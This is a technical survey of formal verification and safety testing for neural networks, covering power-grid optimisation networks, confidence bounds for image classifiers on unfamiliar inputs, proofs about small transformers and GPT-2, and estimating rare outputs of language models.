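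Engineers can also retrain a network using the inputs where a verifier finds errors. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) recommends this for networks that predict whether a grid is secure. The engineers label each misclassified point correctly, add it to the training data, retrain the network and repeat until it is robust enough. Each retrained network needs a new proof, because fixing one error can create another elsewhere.

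Training can apply penalties at inputs that have no solved examples. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added 50,000 random demands without solutions and penalised any departure from the conditions that the cheapest generation plan must satisfy. The proven worst-case generator violation fell from 365 to 133 MW on a 39-bus grid, from 572 to 209 MW on a 118-bus grid, and from 1,725 to 696 MW on a 162-bus grid.

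On the 118-bus grid, the average violation in the test data rose from 0.66 to 3.01 MW at the same time, so anyone choosing by the average would have picked the network with the larger worst case. The cost results were also mixed. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis write that the worst excess cost improved on all three grids, but in their own figures it rose from 58 to 69 per cent on the 162-bus grid.

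### Training against the proved worst case

A penalty at random points doesn't cover the inputs between them. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, included the worst generator violation over the whole range in the training error. They tested this on DC and AC problems for grids of 39 to 162 buses. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, explain that this method was too slow for large networks because it needed several networks and a computationally demanding optimisation at every step.

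Giraud and colleagues replaced the exact search during training with CROWN, the linear-bound method, which quickly gives an upper bound on each violation over the whole range. Training reduces the average of these bounds along with the ordinary error. AC power also involves products of voltage and current, which the method encloses between flat surfaces. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, for example, then xy is at least 0 and at least x + y − 1, and at most x and at most y. At x = y = 0.5, these bounds allow any value from 0 to 0.5, although the product is 0.25. Narrower ranges for x and y give tighter bounds, so training first reduces violations of voltage and current limits and only later those of generator limits.

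The researchers compared two designs on grids of 57 to 793 buses. One predicts generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional solver, which finds the state of the grid by repeated approximation. Linear bounds cannot be computed through that solver, so the proofs for this design do not cover line flows. On the 300-bus grid, this design overloaded a line by up to 1.77 per unit (multiples of a reference value) in the test data, and there is no formal bound on how much worse the overload could get.

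The other design predicts the voltage at every bus, from which explicit formulas give all the other quantities. After training, Giraud and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to find the lowest violation limit they could prove within 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones. These are the results for generator power, in per unit:

| Buses | Ordinary training: worst in test data | Ordinary training: proved limit | Training with bounds: worst in test data | Training with bounds: proved limit |
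|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The true worst case could be anywhere between 0.75 and 3,820, because the verifier often ran out of time. The ratio of the two figures therefore doesn't measure how far the data understate the worst case. The ratios from Venzke and colleagues do, because their solver closed the optimality gap. Sampling also widens the difference in this study, because the researchers drew demands that mostly rise and fall together but proved the limits for every combination in the box.

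Training with bounds barely changed the worst violations in the test data, except on the 57-bus grid, where it tripled them. It clearly made the networks easier to verify, but it is uncertain how much safer it made them. The narrower limits are still useful, since the true worst case on the 118-bus grid is now known to lie between 1.48 and 2.32, which is at most 1.6 times the worst violation in the test data.

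Giraud and colleagues argue that the networks learned the set of workable plans more precisely, but the 793-bus results only partly support this. The network has to reproduce the active power each load draws, and its average accuracy at this fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent. For reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work, accuracy fell from 81.7 to 72.0 per cent.

Their proofs rule out line overloads on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, the proved voltage violation fell from 53 to 0.35 per unit. That is still 35 per cent of the nominal voltage, which the researchers acknowledge is probably too much for widespread use. They consider the remaining generator violations less serious because software can cut any setting back to the generator's limit. Operators cannot set voltages and line flows directly. Cutting back one generator also leaves a shortfall that another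 has to cover, which changes the line flows.

In *Optimization Learning*, Van Hentenryck (2025) instead builds the correction into the network as a final repair step that produces a plan within all the limits. This leaves the excess cost as the main quantity to bound. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* addresses that problem for DC grids of up to 1,354 buses, with a six-hour limit per search.

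## Image classifiers: bounding confidence on inputs unlike the training data

Many inputs to an image classifier have no correct label, whereas a power engineer can calculate the correct plan even for a level of demand that nobody recorded. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as dogs, ships and lorries, returns one of those ten labels even when the input is a chimpanzee or random noise. Instead of a correct label, a specification for such inputs can require low confidence, so that the surrounding software can pass the image to a person or switch to a safe state.

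A classifier calculates a score f for each of its K classes and converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K)]

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Its lowest possible value is 1/K, when all the scores are equal.

### Why confidence rises far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU classifiers almost always violate this specification if inputs can grow without limit. The proof follows an input as it moves away from the origin in a straight line:

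1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear on each. A straight path cannot leave a convex region and return to it, so the path eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, every class's score changes at a constant rate. The class whose score has the highest rate pulls ahead of every other class, and its lead grows in proportion to the distance.
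3. Confidence depends exponentially on these leads, so it approaches 1.

Suppose a classifier trained on hen's eggs weighing 45 to 75 grams labels each egg "small" or "large" by its weight w in grams. The score for "large" is ReLU(0.2(w − 60)) and the score for "small" is ReLU(0.2(60 − w)). With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−D)), where D is the higher score minus the lower. A 75-gram egg has D = 3 and a confidence of 95.3 per cent. A 1,000-gram object, too heavy to be a hen's egg, has D = 188 and a confidence within 10⁻⁸¹ of 1.

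The theorem requires that no two classes' scores change in exactly the same way in the outer regions. It also excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest-rising score. A network that breaks the first condition can still be unsafe. If the score for "large" stopped rising at 75 grams, D would stay at 3, and the machine would label every heavier object "large" with 95.3 per cent confidence.

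Adjusting the scores afterwards, commonly by dividing them all by a constant, does not help either. Dividing by 10 lowers the confidence for the 75-gram egg to 57 per cent but leaves it above 99.999 per cent for the 1,000-gram object.

Pixel values have fixed limits, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent, then clipped every pixel to the valid range. Ordinary networks trained on four standard image collections still classified at least 98.7 per cent of the resulting images with confidence above 95 per cent.

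They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced the average confidence on new noise images from 82.5 to 10 per cent, the lowest possible value. But a search that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the average to 98.5 per cent. An acceptance test that only sampled noise images would therefore have wrongly accepted the network. Training on the worst images found by such a search kept the average after the search at 11.2 per cent, but there was no proof that a better search couldn't raise it. The average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, stayed at 76 per cent.

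### Adding a density model

Some networks become less confident as inputs get farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, in which each class score is a sum of terms that are centred on the training points and shrink toward zero with distance from them. Far from all the training points, every score is close to zero, so the classes have nearly equal probabilities.

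Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, gave ReLU classifiers a similar property by combining them with two density models. One estimates how common an input is among the training data, and the other how common it is among images in general. For the second, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs. If r is the first density divided by the second, and the two kinds of input are assumed to be equally likely, the combined probability of a class is

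(r × network's probability + 1/K) / (r + 1).

The network's probability is at most 1, so the confidence cannot exceed (r + 1/K)/(r + 1). Both densities are sums of bell curves, and training keeps the curves for general images at least twice as wide as those for the training data. The density of the training data therefore falls faster with distance, so r approaches zero and the limit on confidence approaches 1/K, whatever the network's scores are. Meinke and Hein also derived an explicit distance beyond which the confidence stays within any chosen margin of 1/K.

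For the egg sorter, let both bell curves be centred on 60 grams, with standard deviations of 10 grams for eggs and 100 grams for objects in general:

| Weight | Network alone | With density models |
|---|---|---|
| 75 g | 95.3% | 84.7% |
| 100 g | 99.97% | 50.2% |
| 1,000 g | almost exactly 100% | 50.0% |

The same formula gives a bound over a whole region. The verifier calculates the egg density at the region's nearest point to the centre and the general density at its farthest point. For weights from 90 to 110 grams, this calculation limits the confidence to 55.6 per cent. The highest limit at any single weight in that range is 55.2 per cent. The regional limit is slightly higher because it combines two distances that no single object can have, which is another case of the dependency problem.

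The density models reduce confidence without changing which class has the highest probability. However, training them together with the network raised the error rate from 5.6 to 5.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3 to 25.9 per cent on CIFAR-100.

To test the guarantee, Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images for each of five data sets and found the largest region around each image in which their classifier's confidence provably stayed within 1.1 times the minimum. They then searched the same regions for inputs on which an ordinary classifier was more confident than on a typical test image, and found them in every region. But noise is easy to tell apart from photographs, and sums of bell curves are too crude to separate a photograph of a chimpanzee from one of a dog.

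### Capping confidence around unfamiliar images

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, addressed these closer images by training with interval bounds. Their method, GOOD, limits the confidence throughout a small box around each unfamiliar training image. To derive the limit, divide the top and bottom of the probability formula by exp(fₖ):

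pₖ = 1 / [exp(f₁ − fₖ) + exp(f₂ − fₖ) + … + exp(f_K − fₖ)]

Let Dₖₗ be an upper bound on fₖ − fₗ throughout the box, with Dₖₖ = 0. Each term exp(fₗ − fₖ) is then at least exp(−Dₖₗ), so

pₖ ≤ 1 / [exp(−Dₖ₁) + exp(−Dₖ₂) + … + exp(−Dₖ_K)].

The largest of these limits on the class probabilities is a formal bound on the classifier's confidence. If there are ten classes and no logit exceeds another by more than D, the bound is 1/(1 + 9·exp(−D)). This is 10 per cent for D = 0, 23 per cent for D = 1 and 94 per cent for D = 5.

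To limit the dependency problem, the program subtracts one class's output weights from the other's and then bounds the difference between the two scores, instead of bounding each score separately.

Training penalises the largest upper bound on any score difference around each unfamiliar image, in addition to the ordinary error on familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew the unfamiliar images from 80 Million Tiny Images and tested the networks on other collections. Their detection score is the probability that a random familiar image receives a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, which is 100 per cent for perfect separation and 50 per cent for guessing. The guaranteed detection score replaces each unfamiliar image's actual confidence with its proved upper limit, so it allows for the worst change within the box around that image.

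| Familiar images | Unfamiliar test images | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, GOOD | Detection score | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.03 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 3.3% |
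| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.01 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.2% |

The guarantee is strong for house numbers, which look quite different from photographs of animals and vehicles. It is almost worthless for letters, although the digit classifier's average confidence on unaltered letters fell from 91.5 to 27.1 per cent. A search for the worst changes to the letters reduced the detection score only to 53.8 per cent, so the true worst case lies between the guaranteed 3.3 per cent and 53.8 per cent. An acceptance test that relied on the guaranteed score might therefore reject a detector that is better than that score indicates.

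### Enforcing the cap on a share of the images

The last row of the table shows a different problem. Even after filtering, the unfamiliar training images included some that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes. Capping confidence around a dog image wrongly treated as unfamiliar also lowers confidence on dogs the network should recognise. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore ranked the unfamiliar images in each training batch by their proved bounds and enforced the cap throughout the box only for the share with the lowest bounds. For the rest, they penalised high confidence only on the image itself.

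| Share with the cap enforced throughout the box | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Detection score against CIFAR-100 | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 24.8% |
| 80% | 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| 100% | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.2% |

Accuracy barely changes, so the choice is between detecting unaltered images and a guarantee for altered ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues considered the 80 per cent setting the best compromise. Its guaranteed score is below 50 per cent, so the proof does not rule out performance worse than guessing. That score is still higher than the network's score with no cap enforced, which a search reduced to 22.5 per cent.

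GOOD needs a fairly shallow network because interval bounds become too loose in deep ones. Its 90.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 matches that of an ordinary network of the same design, but deeper networks are more accurate, so the figures understate how much accuracy GOOD loses.

### A separate detector

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed most of this cost by dividing the work between two networks. A small detector, trained with interval bounds, estimates the probability q that an image is familiar. A separate classifier of any design assigns the class probabilities. The combined probability of a class is

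q × classifier's probability + (1 − q)/K.

The confidence is therefore at most 1/K + q(K − 1)/K. If interval arithmetic proves that q is at most 0.2 throughout a box, a ten-class system's confidence there is at most 28 per cent, even if the classifier's own confidence reaches 100 per cent. The verifier only has to bound one output, not the difference between every pair of classes.

The design, called ProoD, also lowers confidence far from the data. The detector's last hidden layer consists of ReLUs, whose outputs are never negative. Along a straight path, each output eventually stays constant or grows without limit. Training makes all the weights from this layer to the detector's final score negative, so any such growth lowers the score and q approaches zero. The proof requires at least one output to grow, which was true in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

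On CIFAR-10, ProoD classified 94.99 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 95.01 per cent for the same classifier with ordinary training. GOOD reached 87.39 per cent when the researchers retrained it on a new collection of unfamiliar images, with the cap enforced on 80 per cent of them. ProoD's guaranteed detection score was higher than GOOD's for unfamiliar images of house numbers (53.3 against 43.4 per cent), but lower for smooth noise (38.2 against 72.9 per cent).

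ProoD also works with larger images and more classes. On a set of high-resolution animal photographs, its guaranteed scores were 57.5 per cent against flowers and 67.4 per cent against aircraft. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ProoD kept nearly all of its accuracy, while GOOD's training failed. However, ProoD's guaranteed scores on CIFAR-100 were lower, between 9 and 22.5 per cent.

A detection score averages over all possible confidence thresholds, but a working system uses only one. Meinke and colleagues found that, at a threshold that lets through 95 per cent of familiar images, neither ProoD nor any other method available at the time could prove a useful limit on the share of altered unfamiliar images that would also get through. This weakness matters more for an acceptance test than the modest detection scores do, because the test must evaluate the system at the threshold it will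 use.

### Enclosing every input the classifier accepts

Each upper bound on confidence holds only in a small box around one sampled image. Experiments found that these bounds are also low for kinds of image absent from training, but that might not hold for other kinds. The guarantees about distance hold only far from the training data, so no proof covers the unfamiliar images between the boxes and that distant region.

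Preimage methods work backwards from a set of outputs to its preimage, the set of all inputs that produce those outputs. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) consider a classifier with an extra "unfamiliar" score, which developers train on examples of unfamiliar data. The classifier accepts an input if some ordinary class scores at least as high as "unfamiliar". If a verifier can enclose all the accepted inputs in a known region, it proves that the classifier rejects everything outside that region.

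Suppose that the egg sorter accepts an object when

m(w) = 3 − ReLU(0.2(w − 60)) − ReLU(0.2(60 − w))

is zero or more, and that the scale can report any weight from 0 to 1,000 grams. To find the heaviest accepted object, the verifier uses the fact that m(w) is not negative for any accepted weight. Adding a positive multiple of m(w) to w therefore cannot make it smaller:

w ≤ w + 5·m(w)

The first ReLU is at least 0.2(w − 60) and the second is at least 0, so m(w) is at most 15 − 0.2w. Substituting this gives w ≤ w + 75 − w = 75. This proves that the machine rejects every object heavier than 75 grams, up to 1,000 grams. A similar calculation gives a lower limit of 45 grams.

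INVPROP, the method of Kotha and colleagues, searches for the best multiplier by gradient ascent. With several inputs, it finds such a limit in each of many directions, and together the limits form a convex enclosure. The calculation starts from the whole allowed input range, so the first limits on the neurons inside the network are very wide. INVPROP uses the condition on the output to narrow them, then repeats the calculation with the new limits. In the egg sorter, the upper limit on the input to the first ReLU falls from 188 to 3 once the verifier uses the fact that accepted weights are at most 75 grams. In one control problem, repeated narrowing reduced the volume of the enclosure by a factor of about 10,000.

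A convex enclosure can also include gaps between groups of data. If the machine accepted hens' eggs from 45 to 75 grams and goose eggs from 120 to 150, the smallest single enclosure would run from 45 to 150. Splitting the range at 100 grams gives two enclosures and proves that the machine rejects eggs between 75 and 120 grams. But whole images have too many inputs for this kind of splitting.

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) present PREMAP2, a program that splits undecided ReLUs, in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. It can compute an outer region that contains every accepted input or an inner region that contains only accepted inputs. It uses random samples to help choose the next split and estimate how closely a region fits, and linear bounds to prove that the region is correct.

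Björklund and colleagues tested the detection of unfamiliar data on a small network with two inputs. PREMAP2 took 2.9 seconds on a CPU to compute an outer region about 1.1 times the size of the true accepted set. INVPROP took 12 seconds on a GPU to compute an outer region 1.14 times the size of that set. PREMAP2 also computed an inner region covering about 90 per cent of the accepted set in 6.9 seconds. An engineer can plot such regions beside the training data to see whether the classifier accepts inputs it should not.

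Unlike the previous version, PREMAP2 can also analyse convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers. Its main application to these networks is to stickers or patches of sunlight on traffic signs. The program lets the pixels inside a patch vary and estimates what proportion of the possible patterns leave the classification unchanged. This allows far more variation in those pixels than a box of radius 0.01 does, but none in the rest of the image.

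## Transformers: what can be proved when almost every input is unseen

The inputs to an image classifier fill a continuous range, but a language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The number of possible inputs of any given length is therefore finite, and running the model on all of them would be a complete proof, as it was for the collision-avoidance networks with rounded inputs. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token prompts, which would take about 200,000 years to run at a million prompts per second.

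Training data cover very little of this range. A text of ten trillion tokens contains at most ten trillion different four-token sequences, fewer than one in 600,000 of those possible. Most of the others are gibberish, but engineers cannot safely ignore them, because attackers use search programs to find strange token strings that bypass a model's safety training.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and uses attention to combine information from different tokens. An attention head computes a query q from the current token, and a key k and a value v from each token it can see. If queries and keys have d numbers each, then

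score of token j = (q · kⱼ) / √d

weight of token j = exp(score of token j) / (sum of exp(score) over all visible tokens)

output = sum of weight × value over all visible tokens.

The second formula is the softmax, which image classifiers also use to turn class scores into probabilities. The weights add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

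Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for proofs that cover every input without running the model on each one. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting weights, each with one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check one by one. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of them.

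The shorter proofs rely on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's weights to work out what procedure it has learned. In these models, the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input 29, 29, 30, 29, the 30 gets about 53 per cent of the attention and the three 29s share the other 47 per cent. If the head copies both numbers equally well, the model outputs 30 by a narrow margin.

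One strategy checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, the model is right on the input 5, 20, 40, 12 if it gives the answer 40 a higher score than any other answer. Each wrong answer's score minus the score of 40 must then be negative. Multiplying this difference by the softmax's denominator, which is always positive, keeps its sign and gives a sum with one term per position. Apart from small effects of the order, the sum for 5, 20, 40, 12 is exactly halfway between the sums for 5, 5, 40, 12 and 20, 20, 40, 12. If both of those are negative for every wrong answer, the sum in between is negative too, and the model is right on all three inputs. Checking about 87,000 combinations of three numbers therefore covers nearly 17 million inputs. To allow for the order, the proof assumes the worst arrangement of each combination.

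The computation needed for this proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Gross and colleagues also tried 100 "sub-cubic" strategies, which consider only two numbers at a time and rely more heavily on the explanation of how the model works. For example, the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the input, so a proof can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for the whole group.

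| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are right on most inputs that the cubic proof leaves out. An acceptance test that required 99 per cent proved accuracy would therefore reject a typical model if it relied on the cubic proof, but accept the same model if it used the full check.

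The last two rows differ because of the dependency problem. Suppose a score is the sum of 10y and −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between 0 and 1. Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, although the sum is never negative. Moving the −10y into the first part before minimising cancels the 10y and gives the correct minimum of 0. Regrouping the model's terms in this way doubles the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

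All these figures are averages over the inputs, so they don't rule out a dangerous output. The cubic proof leaves about 787,000 inputs unproved in a typical model. Because it settles inputs individually, an engineer could check the rest by running the model on them. This is impractical for longer inputs. With 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs, and running the model on all of them would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent, which leaves 11.6 per cent of the inputs, or over 10³⁵, unproved.

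### Why small errors add up

A shorter proof has to replace parts of the model with something simpler and allow for the difference. In the largest-number models, a table gives the attention score for every pair of tokens. Nearly all of the table follows a single pattern, in which the score rises steadily with the size of the number. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so using it to approximate the whole table introduces only a small error.

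But computing the whole table means multiplying four smaller tables together, which a very short proof is meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues found that approximating each of the four separately, and assuming the errors combined in the worst possible way, gave a limit on the error that was orders of magnitude larger than the true error and made the accuracy bound worthless.

A rough calculation shows how this happens. Each number in a product of two such tables is a sum of 32 terms. If the errors in the terms have random signs, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of typically about √32, or 5.7, times a single error. Without information about the signs, a proof must allow for 32 times a single error. The limit is then too large by a factor of 5.7 after one multiplication and about 180 after three. Interval arithmetic loses precision in deep networks for much the same reason.

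A better account of the model can remove some of this excess by explaining why certain errors cancel. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, and that the errors cancel only as random noise does. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about the typical case, which would give up the guarantee.

Follow-up work extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies it to a network with layers of ReLU neurons, which the largest-number models lack. The network performs modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Its neurons act like the sample points in a numerical estimate of the area under a curve, so a limit on the error of that estimate also limits the layer's error. The resulting bound holds for all inputs, and the time to compute it grows linearly with the number of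 parameters.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports useful bounds for a large fraction of the models it examined. Many of the models for which the proof failed did not work as the researchers had proposed. A failed proof can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. This dependence on a correct explanation is a drawback in an acceptance test, because a perfectly accurate model may fail if nobody has understood how it works.

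### What makes attention hard to bound

Verifiers for larger transformers usually try to prove local robustness, as is done for images, rather than cover every prompt. They allow small changes to the numbers in one prompt's embeddings, which lets them use interval and linear bounds.

In an ordinary ReLU network, each weighted sum multiplies varying inputs by fixed weights. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which presented the first verifier for transformers, explains that attention instead multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, all of which depend on the input. The softmax also divides one varying quantity by another.

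That verifier encloses each product between two planes, much as the power-grid proofs enclosed products of voltage and current. When q and k lie between 0 and 1, both are upper limits on qk, but the verifier always uses q. At q = 1 and k = 0 it therefore allows a product of 1, although the true product is 0. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two limits by writing the smaller one as

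q − ReLU(q − k).

The verifier can then apply existing linear bounds for ReLUs and adjust their slopes for each case. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,400 verification tasks across ten models that classify the sentiment of text. They got more precise results on most tasks, but verification took somewhat longer.

The softmax brings back the dependency problem. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with fixed values of 10 and 12, and both scores lie between 0 and 0.85. Each weight then lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Treating the weights as independent gives an output range of 6.6 to 15.4, although a weighted average of 10 and 12 must lie between 10 and 12. Because the weights add up to 1, the true range is 10.6 to 11.4.

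Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that this exact range is easy to find for any number of tokens if the limits on each score are known and the values are fixed. To find the lowest output, their method sorts the tokens by value and tries every cut-off, giving tokens below it their highest possible score and the rest their lowest. With 49 tokens, this takes 50 cases instead of 2⁴⁹. On small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with each pixel varying by up to 0.03, the method raised the share of images proved robust from 46.5 to 92.5 per cent. It helped much less on all ten digits, where, with 16 tokens and the same pixel change, it proved only 1.2 per cent of images robust, compared with 0.1 per cent for ordinary linear bounds.

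In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) argues that transformers are hard to verify because of the product of query and key, whereas Rezazadeh and Davoodi attribute the difficulty to the softmax. Ataei proves that if the query is fixed, a program can find a head's exact worst case efficiently. If the query varies too, and each token's numbers vary within a box, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. Rezazadeh and Davoodi's own results are consistent with Ataei's argument, since their method handles the softmax exactly and still loses precision by treating the scores as independent.

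Ataei's own method tracks how the scores and values vary together. When the region's radius is halved, the amount by which the bound exceeds the true output range falls to about a quarter, while the range itself falls only to about half, so the bound becomes nearly exact for small regions. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, it was tighter than linear bounds, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. However, each bound covers a single head, not the whole model, which has 144 heads with other layers in between.

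### Certificates for GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and examined all of GPT-2 small, along with single layers of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They note that a related 2025 method became intractable at the scale of BERT, an earlier language model, because the method's description of the possible values grew with every layer. Their program avoids this by approximating all the layers at once with a linear function around the original prompt.

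For each prompt, the team compared the program's result with a search for counterexamples. The share of cases in which the search found none is an upper limit on what any correct verifier could prove:

| Model and specification | Largest change to each embedding number | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer: the same token gets the most attention | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
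| GPT-2 small, second layer: same specification | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer: same specification | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 small, whole model: the predicted next token stays ahead of its 19 closest rivals | 0.002 | 90% | 90% |

The last row covers 50 prompts. When the specification included every token in the vocabulary, the certified share fell from 45 prompts to 20.

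Zhang and colleagues call these results sound, but the certificates for the whole model are not formal bounds in the strict sense. Beyond the first layer, the results depend on an estimate of the error in the linear approximation. The program estimates this error by sampling, which can miss the largest error, and doubles the result for the whole of GPT-2. A proven limit exists, but it is looser. The team found no counterexample to any certificate in 450 tests, which is good evidence for the certificates.

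The regions are also very small. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest single-token replacement. The original prompt is the only real text in such a region, whereas a small neighbourhood of an image contains other images that a camera could record. Even a perfect proof would therefore cover no unseen prompt. It would show how stable the model's internal calculation is, which is what Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know.

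A list of permitted token replacements would be a more useful specification, and Ataei shows how to find the exact worst case over such a list for a single head. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also works with real prompts. The researchers made a model of GPT-2's size easier to analyse by removing the normalisation steps after training and replacing some attention heads with short programs. They then verified a three-connection circuit that decides how to close a quotation, over 1,280 prompts specified in advance. The result applies only to those prompts and that task, and the researchers say they do not aim to verify whole language models.

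### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

If a proof is infeasible, an engineer can try to estimate how often a model produces a bad output. Ordinary sampling helps little when the output is very rare, since 65,536 random prompts will almost certainly miss an output that occurs once in a billion prompts. A service that handles a billion prompts a day would still produce it about once a day.

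Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods of estimating the probability that a transformer would predict a particular next token. They tested models with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each prompt came from one of eight sources, such as random English words or pieces of Python code, with every token drawn independently. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion prompts per source. Each method could use only 65,536 runs.

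Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts that are likely to trigger the output and corrects for the oversampling. Suppose the output occurs exactly when a certain token appears, which happens once in a million prompts. If the program puts that token in half of its prompts, it counts each of those as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002 of an occurrence, and the average over all the prompts it draws is again one in a million.

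The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values, so they don't need to find a triggering prompt. The better one splits the model's final internal values into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial samples. If the parts are not independent, the estimate may be wrong.

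Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the splitting method. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that do not search for inputs that produce a given output. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find a prompt that led to a chosen output, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

The score for each estimate is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability, q is the estimate, and a perfect score is zero. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits a safety test, because an underestimate can lead to accepting an unsafe model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and therefore estimates their probability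 as zero. An acceptance test that relied on such an estimate would pass the models whose dangerous prompts are hardest to find.

The probability of drawing a triggering prompt depends on where the prompts come from. An attacker who knows such a prompt can use it every time, however rare it is in ordinary text. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing prompts from a source that could produce any possible prompt, but this makes the probabilities to be estimated even smaller.

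### The dispute over proof for advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently capable AI systems should have to demonstrate that those systems are safe. Society already demands this of critical infrastructure, and some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous. The paper proposes an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model.

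The most common objection concerns the model of the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. He argues that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that specifying biological harm would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of general AI systems.

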